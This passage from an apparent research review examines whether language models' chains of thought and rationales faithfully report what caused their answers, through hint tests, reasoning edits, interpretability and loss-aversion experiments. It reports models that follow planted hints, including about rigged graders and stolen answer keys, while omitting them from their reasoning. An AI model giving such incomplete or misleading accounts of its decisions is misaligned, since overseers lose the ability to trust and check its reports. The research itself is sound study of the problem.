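This could distort the comparison if people tend to mention the one thing that struck them while models list every difference they can find. The weights would then partly reflect differences in how people and models explain their judgments. Asking everyone to rate all 12 features would avoid the problem, but it would also suggest cues that some had not considered.

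Because each person made only one judgment, the human weights are averages over the group. If half the participants relied on length but mentioned punctuation, and the other half did the reverse, the group's stated and decision weights could match perfectly even though nobody described their own decision correctly. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 100 choices from each person. Zhao and colleagues' results show that people's explanations fit the judgments of people in general, but not that individuals know which cues they used.

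### Other kinds of text

All the answers came from eight short stories, and interrogators could not question the writers. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that both people and models were worse at identifying an AI from a conversation transcript than people who had taken part in the conversation. A judge who can ask questions gets cues that a list of features in a finished text cannot include.

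The AI's instructions matter too. Punctuation and typos gave away the GPT models in Zhao and colleagues' study, possibly because nobody told the models to sound human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked for five minutes with GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. They judged it to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. If a model imitated people's typing, GPT-5's most useful cues could become misleading, and GPT-5's explanations might then match its choices better or worse than they did here.

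## Changing the prompt, the written reasoning or the network

GPT-5 tended to attribute answers with more punctuation to an AI, but something else that occurs alongside punctuation may have caused those verdicts. To separate the two, researchers can change one possible cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the rationale reflects the change. Freedman and Toni ran this kind of experiment by making two options equal on one attribute.

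Researchers can also add a sentence to the prompt, edit a model's written reasoning before it answers, or change the activity inside the network. These experiments test different things, and a rationale that passes one often fails another.

### Hints in the prompt

In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model first chose B and now chooses C, the hint probably caused the switch. Researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor.

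The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as a common test for sycophancy. Researchers keep the task fixed, vary only the user's stated preference, and measure how far the answers shift. To test faithfulness, they also need the rationales.

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests for chains of thought in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me*, suggested answers and similar features in the prompt changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

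Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions about academic subjects. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, which gave 29,880 hinted runs. In 10,276 of them, about a third, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an LLM judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason in 69.7% of those 10,276 cases:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Answers that switched | Share of these that acknowledged the hint |
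| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (of 612 switched answers) for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% (of 899) for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

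Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit they deferred to an expert or to their own earlier answer, and that safety training encourages them to discuss stolen answers and rigged graders. Some of the low rate for the first hint may simply be due to models changing their answers between attempts. A model that could answer either B or C may switch to C on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the hint, and Young ran each question without a hint only once, which is too few times to detect this.

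A sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the first position, and 186 answers switched to that wrong answer. If as many answers switched for unrelated reasons when the hint mentioned an earlier conversation, these would make up more than a quarter of the 650, and a chain of thought that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases.

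In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of 1,193 switched answers, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judges may have applied different standards. The type of hint also matters. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most hint tests use wrong answers, so they may provide little evidence about influences that lead a model to the right one.

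All these rates describe the chain of thought, which users may never see. Young also searched for words related to the hints in both the reasoning and the final response. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a response that gives only a letter leaves out every reason. Asking for an explanation in the response would show whether models leave out the hint even when they give other reasons.

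### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Suppose a model switches to C and writes, "The professor says C. Working through the options, C also fits the formula best." This explanation mentions the hint but gives the formula as the reason for choosing C.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the measured rate of faithfulness depends on whether such cases count. He applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought. A search for 38 word patterns classified 74.4% as faithful. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the chains that the search had missed. The 69.7% above came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason.

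The methods differed most on the professor hint. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases, only the search with the panel found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The judges disagreed because they applied different definitions, not because they made random mistakes.

The right definition depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention is enough to alert someone that the prompt contained a hint. But someone who wants to know why the model chose C may be worse off with the invented rationale above than with no mention at all, because the rationale suggests that the model reached C independently.

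The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the search and panel but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These results contradict Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings were stable. No people labeled the cases, so we can't tell from the study which method comes closest to a careful human reader's judgment.

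### What a missing hint shows

If the model writes "C satisfies the second equation" and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that influenced its answer. Its statement about the equation may still be true, and the equation may also have influenced the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use this distinction to challenge the claim that chains of thought are not explanations. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that any written account of a network's computation has to leave things out. A hint test can therefore classify an incomplete rationale as unfaithful.

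But some omissions matter more than others. Someone who reads only about the equation would expect the model to choose C without the hint too, but it chose B. The rationale may therefore mislead the reader about what decided the answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to distinguish incomplete rationales from unfaithful ones by generating 128 responses to each question. They kept the responses that followed the hint and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought would mention it. With the professor hint and 16 chains, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for two Llama models. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

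They interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the model had used the hint all along but often didn't write it down. But a small chance of mentioning the hint adds up over many attempts. If each chain mentions it with a probability of 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 = 0.89

and a user who sees a single rationale would still have an 87% chance of getting one that omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints count against mere chance. Those results would also be flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

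Their LLM judge was unreliable too. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such errors when most chains don't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests, described below, using only chains that contained none of the hint's words. Their findings did not change.

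### Editing the reasoning

A chain of thought can mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers edit the written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it, as Lanham and colleagues did with Claude models in 2023.

Take an invented problem in which 12 boxes hold 8 pens each and 6 pens are missing. The model writes "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 6 = 90" and answers 90. A researcher could make these changes:

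- *Truncation:* Cut the text after 96 and ask for the answer. If the model still gives 90, it did not need to write the last step.
- *An inserted error:* Change 96 to 86. An answer of 80 suggests that the model used the written number, while 90 suggests that it ignored or corrected it.
- *Paraphrase:* Reword the steps without changing their meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the exact wording.

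According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham and colleagues considered a model's reasoning post-hoc if the answer stayed the same without it, and saw no strong grounds for believing such reasoning to be faithful. By this measure, faithfulness increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The 2024 paper questions whether this pattern holds beyond the one family of models that Lanham and colleagues tested.

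The fall could also occur because a larger model can solve the pen problem without writing anything down, so cutting its reasoning has no effect. Its two written steps could still correctly describe how it got 90, even if it didn't need to write them.

Edits can also produce misleading positive results. If a model would never write "12 × 8 = 86", it may respond to the oddness of the text and not to the number. In one test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced a whole chain with three dots, which leaves an even stranger text. A different answer shows that the original text made a difference, but the dots might have disrupted the model, or the model might have needed only part of the chain.

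Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. Replacing the text changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black-squares hint. In another test, they trained a model to forget one reasoning step and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain of thought. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on the three-dots test and worse on the forgetting test. The same chain can therefore count as faithful or unfaithful depending on whether the test checks for a mention of the hint, an effect of the text or an effect of what the model has learned.

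They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning. They combined prompts and chains of thought from runs with and without the hint, then recorded the probability of the hinted answer. Here are invented figures:

| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
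| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.35 |

With the reasoning held fixed, the hint's direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. With the professor hint, all three small models showed a real indirect effect on every set of questions, even though their reasoning did not mention the professor. Results for larger models were less uniform. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

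An indirect effect means that the text influenced the answer, but it does not make the text an accurate report. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. The argument would have helped cause the answer but would leave out why the model argued for C.

### Steps that look important

Most chains of thought have many steps, and a reader who wants to understand the answer has to decide which ones mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text contains enough information to identify those steps.

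They measured a step's importance without writing any artificial text. They stopped a model just before the step, let it finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same just after the step:

importance = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, but only the second uncovered a mistake, a wrong sign in A's coordinates.

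Du and colleagues used small Qwen3 models and mathematical problems. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Only about 2% of steps in the main comparison met this threshold. Language models, rather than people, had to find these steps, and the researchers had trained some of these models for the task.

Untrained judges did poorly, with the best scoring about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mainly when the answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges considered most important, 55 to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, close to the limit of 61 to 62%. In responses with correct answers, only 8 to 16% were consequential, against a limit of 72%. The wrong answers may have been easier for the judges because the decisive step was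 often the one in which the model stated its answer.

These results suggest that when a codebook tells qualitative coders to code the consideration that a writer treats as decisive, they may choose a sentence that sounds decisive but did not change the answer. The size of the problem could differ for short moral rationales, though, because they are very different from mathematical reasoning.

A step may be necessary even if its measured importance is zero. If a model reliably works out that 12 × 8 = 96, its chance of giving 90 as the final answer is as high before it writes that step as after. Writing 86 instead of 96 might still have made the final answer wrong. Du and colleagues acknowledge that measured importance differs from necessity. Their measure identifies the points where the outcome was still open, which is only one meaning of importance.

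The same point affects one of their broader conclusions. With extended reasoning, the share of responses that had a good chance of being correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 continuations included further reasoning, so a high chance at the start may only mean that the model reasons reliably. It could still need every line of that reasoning to reach the answer.

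They also combined their method with a hint test, in which a model judged whether someone had behaved badly. The model gave the hinted answer in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one reasoning step that affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%. The hint often determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the hint could not change the answer. Such a sentence would pass a hint test but fail a test for steps that have an effect.

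### Inside the network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural research, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic research, which examines the computation in between. Mechanistic research could in principle compare the process a model describes with the one that took place.

In March 2025, Anthropic published one paper introducing a way to trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response, and another applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison, 2025). In one example, the model said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but its internal activity showed that it had used other methods.

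One way to add 47 and 38 without carrying is to estimate that the total is in the mid-eighties and separately work out that it ends in 5. If someone did this but explained their answer with the carrying method taught in school, they would be giving a plausible theory of how people add, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave plausible theories of their own behaviour. Some descriptions of carrying may still be true, since a model that writes out each digit before answering may well use what it has written.

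The order in which a model writes its words can also be misleading. In a forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers describes asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude answered "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", it had to anticipate a word beginning with a vowel, and the researcher reports that it did work backwards from "astronomer". A model might similarly settle on an answer before it writes the first reason for it.

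*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, finds evidence both for and against the view that a model's written steps describe how it reaches its answer. Models use the text they write as a kind of external memory, reusing earlier results in later steps. But they also often run several pathways in parallel, including shortcuts, which a list of steps cannot fully describe.

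More recent experiments change the network's internal activity directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes copying activity from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. The altered runs then behaved more like the runs they were copied from. This suggests that the activity contributes to the answer, but this could happen whether or not the written reasoning describes that activity correctly.

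*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether individual rationales are faithful. For each sentence of reasoning, the method traces which internal features contributed to a few of the most informative words. It then builds two maps of how the sentences relate to one another, one from those traces and one from the network's general representation of each sentence. The more the two maps differ, the more likely the method is to label the rationale unfaithful.

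Shen and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on four labelled datasets. But the labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, not a known record of the computation, and the traces come from a simplified replacement for parts of the network. The method can therefore match the labels without identifying the process that produced each answer.

Another approach, used in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), is to prevent a model from using either the prompt or its reasoning when it produces the answer. If hiding the reasoning changes the answer a great deal, the reasoning seems necessary.

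They tried this on two models, using only science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four LLM judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. But hiding the reasoning had less effect on Qwen3-8B, so the necessity measure ranked the two models in the opposite order. Other measures, such as one based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning, ranked them in the same order as the judges.

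Jia and colleagues conclude that the first measure is biased. That measure may also have measured something different from what the judges did. If Qwen3-8B wrote that it was following the hint, it could still give the same answer with its reasoning hidden, because the hint would remain in the prompt. Its rationale would then be honest but unnecessary.

### Training rationales to predict behaviour

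A rationale that correctly identifies what mattered should help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Hase and Potts (2026) turn this idea into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

Suppose a model answers C when the prompt mentions the professor and B when it doesn't, but its chain of thought for C discusses only the equation. A second language model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts that the model would also answer C without the professor. The prediction is wrong, so the researchers treat the reasoning as a bad example. The model then rewrites the reasoning to state that the professor influenced the answer, and the researchers keep the new version if it leads the simulator to predict B. They train the model to produce reasoning like the versions they keep and unlike the misleading ones.

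A model can't succeed by blaming the professor every time. If it would have answered C anyway, that claim leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. Hase and Potts score both kinds of error together:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

If the simulator detects 90% of influenced answers but clears only 40% of the others, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

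The training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on logical inference problems. It worked better than telling the model how the researchers would test it or increasing its reasoning effort. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they improved more.

The gains were much smaller when the changed question did more than remove a hint. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The training improved predictions of the model's answers to these by about 2 points. They made the test hard by selecting questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed.

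The training also did not carry over to hints against an answer. A model that had learned to report the influence of "the professor favours C" got no better at reporting the influence of "the professor thinks C is wrong". This suggests that it had learned to describe a familiar kind of influence rather than to report whatever had changed its decision.

A model trained with Hase and Potts's method may defer to the professor as often as before but say so more accurately, because the method does not try to stop models from following hints. Pres and colleagues point out that developers can also do the reverse and train a model's behaviour to match its descriptions. Jia and colleagues change the training so that answers depend less directly on the prompt and more on the written reasoning. In their experiments, this made shortcuts more visible in the text and, in some settings, made models less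 likely to follow wrong hints.

A rationale that improves predictions may still not come from the decision it describes. As in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, the model could be repeating a stored description of itself, such as "I usually defer to professors on difficult questions." To test this, researchers could find difficult questions on which the model does not defer to the professor and check whether its rationale changes too.

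## When a rationale explains a decision

Hase and Potts trained models to write rationales that help readers predict the models' behaviour, but a rationale can do this and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what else a rationale must do to explain a decision, and some doubt that it has to report causes at all.

### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

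*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper by Wenshuo Wang (May 2026), sets a demanding standard for language models that explain people's decisions. Wang distinguishes three achievements that researchers often treat as one.

Suppose Anna turns down a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100. The three achievements would be:

| Achievement | What the model does | Evidence for it |
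| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision prediction | Predicts that Anna will refuse | Its predictions of new choices are accurate |
| Rationale generation | Writes "Losing $100 would upset her more than winning $110 would please her" | Readers or experts find its reasons convincing |
| Decision explanation | Correctly identifies what made her refuse | Tests link the account to a particular cause and count against other accounts |

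Anna may refuse the bet because she gives losses more weight than gains (loss aversion), because she dislikes uncertainty of any kind, or because she refuses all bets on principle. A model that has learned that most people refuse such bets will predict her choice correctly in all three cases, so its success can't show which reason is hers.

A convincing rationale doesn't necessarily explain the decision either. The sentence about being upset could come from a psychology textbook, and a model could attach it to any refused bet. People also give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

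Predicting choices and giving suitable reasons for them could prove a lot together, even if each proves little alone. To address this possibility, Wang describes a system with two parts. One part predicts choices from statistical patterns, and the other writes a suitable reason for each predicted choice. This system would do well at both tasks, although the part that writes the reasons has no information about Anna's motives.

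Wang considers reasoning stronger evidence when it helps a model make its prediction. In a 2025 paper that Wang discusses, Zhu and colleagues trained models to reason in writing while predicting people's risky choices, and rewarded them for correct predictions. But a model that wrote "loss aversion" about someone who merely disliked uncertainty could still predict correctly and be rewarded.

The argument is sound, but it can make prediction look less useful than it is. If Anna also refuses a coin toss in which she can't lose anything, she probably dislikes uncertainty. A prediction about that second bet would help identify the cause, because the two explanations lead to different predictions. Many of the tests Wang recommends are predictions of this kind.

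Wang sets four requirements for anyone who claims that a model explains a decision:

1. *State the target.* The claim has to specify what the model is supposed to be right about, such as a preference, a rule, what the person paid attention to, or the influence of the situation.
2. *Exclude weaker rivals.* These include the system with two parts, a model that repeats textbook theories, and a model trained to write whatever its judges find convincing.
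3. *Use evidence that suits the target.* Eye movements may show what a shopper attended to, but they are no help in a study of old policy decisions.
4. *Limit the claim.* Success with one kind of bet and one group of people does not show that the model can explain decisions in general.

Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold and requires a study to rule out only the rival explanations that its design makes likely. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same study meets the standard.

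### Models that explain their own choices

The argument still works when a model explains its own choice, with some changes. The predictions now come from the researchers' behavioural model, and different processes inside the network could produce the same decision weights. In the hint tests, models also wrote convincing reasons that left out what had changed their answers. A single network now makes the choice and writes the reason, which makes a connection between them more likely but does not guarantee one.

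One of Wang's demands no longer applies when a model explains its own refusal, because the model has to describe its own computation. A model explaining Anna's refusal could describe its own computation faithfully and still be wrong about why she refused. Suitable evidence is also easier to get for the model than for Anna, because researchers can repeat the model's choice thousands of times, edit its written reasoning and examine its network.

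But asking a model for reasons can change its decision, as it did in Samway and colleagues' dilemmas. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. The stated target for a model's own choices therefore has to include whether the prompt asked for reasons. This isn't necessary for Anna's decision, because she made it before the model wrote about it.

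### Testing a claim of loss aversion

Suppose a language model refuses Anna's bet and writes that losing would hurt more than winning would please. A researcher concludes that it refused because it is loss-averse. The target is the weight the model gives to losses, λ, in a formula such as

value of the bet = 1/2 × gain − 1/2 × λ × loss

If λ is 1, losses and gains count equally. The model should accept a bet whenever the gain is more than λ times the loss, so refusing to risk $100 for $110 implies a λ of at least 1.1, provided nothing else affected the choice.

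*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) estimates λ by keeping the gain at $6 and raising the loss. If a model accepts a loss of $4 but refuses a loss of $5, λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is the midpoint, 1.35.

A preference for certainty could produce the same refusals and therefore the same estimate. A model with this preference could also write the same sentence about losses, because that is a common explanation for refusing a bet. To separate the two, a researcher could add or subtract the same amount from every outcome. In each row below, the coin toss is worth $5 more on average than the certain option:

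| Certain option | Coin toss | Model with λ = 2 | Model that prefers certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Win $110 or lose $100 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Win $100 | Win $210 or nothing | Accepts | Refuses |
| Lose $110 | Lose $210 or nothing | Accepts | Refuses |

These predictions assume that the model counts gains and losses from zero. If it instead counts them from the certain $100, getting nothing is a loss, and the model might refuse that toss too. Wang recommends testing this by changing the starting point in the prompt.

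Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models all three kinds of bet, with stakes of up to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. When the coin toss and the certain option were worth the same on average, eight of the nine models took the toss in only 11 to 38% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that use extended reasoning.

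For many models, a preference for certainty is at least as good an explanation as loss aversion. Very slight loss aversion could also settle a tie, but only when the bet includes both a gain and a loss.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to 50. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size about halfway to the bottom. A model that wrote "losing would hurt more" could therefore be contradicting its own ratings.

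The ratings do not reliably show what caused the models' choices either. They did not consistently explain the choices better than the sums of money did. Two models also rated many outcomes together, and in those ratings the extra intensity of gains disappeared or reversed.

Even a λ of 2 might not reflect a lasting preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, summaries of research that put people's λ at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. The λ in the summary predicted how loss-averse the models' own choices were, even though the research described loss aversion as a bias. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may account for much of this effect. But if a model's λ depends on what the prompt says about other people, explaining a choice by saying the model is loss-averse will not help much in predicting its choices elsewhere.

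All these tests examine the model's choice. To find out whether its rationale depends on what caused that choice, researchers could test agents whose mechanisms are known, as Wang suggests. They could fine-tune one copy of a model to give losses double weight and another to prefer certainty, using only examples of choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their agents.

Both copies would refuse Anna's bet. If both then wrote that losing would hurt more, that explanation would be true of the first copy only by coincidence. If each copy instead gave a different reason that matched why it refused, the researchers would have evidence that this model can explain why it refuses bets like Anna's. They would still need to test it on other kinds of decisions.

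### A causal standard for chains of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a similarly demanding standard to the reasoning that models write before they answer. A faithful chain of thought must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another. They break this down into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance:* If a step were replaced by its opposite, the answer should change.
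- *Causal dependence:* The answer should result from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness:* The chain should include every critical cause.
- *Soundness:* The reasoning should meet the proper standards, such as those of logic.

A triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", a model may copy it into its working and answer 32. The working then looks like an ordinary calculation, even though the model took the answer from the prompt.

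Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, because the model itself may reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement is more sensible, because a model that miscalculates 12 × 8 as 86, uses that number and writes it down has given a faithful account of its mistake.

Causal relevance has the same weakness as changing one attribute at a time. If loss aversion and a preference for certainty were each enough to make a model refuse Anna's bet, both could count as irrelevant.

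Barez and colleagues expect a chain of thought to work as a simplified causal model of what happened, not to describe every computation. This standard is less strict than the paper's title suggests, but it doesn't specify how large an effect has to be to matter. In the hotel experiment, for example, a hotel's place in the list had only a small influence, but it could decide between two similar hotels.

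To show that the issue matters in practice, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% rely on the written reasoning being an accurate account of the model's computation. The estimate may be far too high. A person who checked 100 of the papers rejected 10 that GPT-4o had put in this group. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in the group, and nearly half of those would be wrong.

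People rationalise too, so why should models meet a higher standard? Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often don't check a model's chain of thought this way. They add that training can teach models to hide their aims, and that researchers can examine a network in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. These are good reasons to check models' explanations, but they don't show that an account must include every important cause before it explains anything.

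### Explaining a choice by a pattern of behaviour

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a stable pattern in how someone acts, would act and, in the version he prefers, consciously feels. He argues that architecture does not determine what someone believes, and compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel like one, whatever brain mechanism is responsible.

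If loss aversion is a disposition, a model is loss-averse if it reliably gives losses more weight across many choices, and we can test this without examining the network. Schwitzgebel points out that "because" can refer to a disposition, as in "the glass broke because it was fragile". This explanation is informative even though it describes no mechanism. It implies that the glass would have broken under blows that other glasses survive, so the blow was probably not unusually hard. Likewise, saying that a model refused a bet "because it is loss-averse" implies that it would accept a similar bet with no possible loss, whereas a model that preferred certainty would refuse that bet too.

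Superficialism also changes how to interpret a mismatch between a model's words and its choices, because it treats what the model writes as part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. A model that writes "safety" but chooses by efficacy has some of the dispositions that go with believing that safety matters most and lacks others. It is an in-between case, not simply a model misreporting a hidden belief. Freedman and Toni, who draw on Schwitzgebel's view, claim only that their models show a weak form of belief limited to particular decisions.

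Schwitzgebel concedes that a system with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, and he uses the term "belief*" for the behavioural pattern alone. He also writes that language models do not generally meet even this lower standard, because they change their answers too easily. For example, in March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then worked out that the answer was cobalt.

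Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough that researchers can predict their behavior well by attributing beliefs to them, which was not always true of early models. The paper tests only single decisions, and it acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models have beliefs.

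A disposition can explain a model's choice even if the model's own rationale is worthless, just as fragility can explain why a glass broke. Superficialism therefore makes it easier for a researcher to explain a choice by loss aversion, but it does less to show that a model wrote "losing would hurt more" because it is loss-averse.

### Approximate explanations

Another reply to the causal standard is that every explanation simplifies. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, a rationale is detailed enough if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. By that measure, a behavioural model with four decision weights could explain a choice made by a network with billions of parameters.

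They acknowledge that a rationale can pass this test and still omit a hint that changed the answer. Such a rationale doesn't explain why the answer changed. Similarly, loss aversion could explain why a model refused Anna's bet and accepted a similar one with no possible loss, but not why the model accepted Anna's bet after the wording changed and the money stayed the same.

An approximate account can therefore explain a decision if it includes whatever made the difference the reader is asking about. Barez and colleagues could accept much of this, since they allow simplified causal models. The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe a rationale that leaves out a decisive hint. Barez and colleagues have the stronger case there, even if the steps the model wrote are accurate, because a hint that reversed the answer is important by almost any measure.

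Zaman and Srivastava concede that some chains of thought are unfaithful and that their tests can't confirm whether a chain includes every factor that influenced the answer. The tests also can't show whether a chain is a shortened account of the route that led to the answer or an account of one route among several.

### Reasons that justify

Reasons can also show that a decision is good, whatever caused it. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a model asked why it gave an answer offers a justification, meaning reasons that, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than a record of its internal activity. People similarly explain their decisions without access to the workings of their brains.

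A doctor choosing between two drugs may want only a justification. The doctor can check "drug A has fewer serious side effects" against clinical trials. If the claim is true, it supports drug A even if the model picked that drug because it was listed first. Barez and colleagues agree that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model copied from similar cases. They warn that the explanation may also hide systematic errors and lead the doctor to trust the model too much.

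*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* goes further, claiming that such justifications are correct in the same sense as causal explanations because they fit the structure of the subject matter. This confuses causes within the subject matter with causes of the decision. Side effects may well cause patients to stop taking a drug, but that doesn't mean the side effects caused the model to reject the drug.

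*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats explaining as a conversation in which a speaker responds to what a listener does not know. If a listener already knows that Anna's bet could lose $100 but not that the model is loss-averse, the helpful answer is to mention the loss aversion. A good explanation can be short partly because it can leave out what the listener already knows. But the speaker's job in this account is to reduce the listener's uncertainty about causes, so the causes chosen to meet the listener's needs still have to be real.

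Wang accepts that a rationale can count as an explanation for someone who wants to understand or challenge a decision, as long as nobody treats it as evidence of what produced the decision. For example, a patient who asks whether drug A is a good choice needs a justification. But even an excellent justification may not tell her whether the model would have recommended the same drug to a man, because that depends on what influenced the recommendation.
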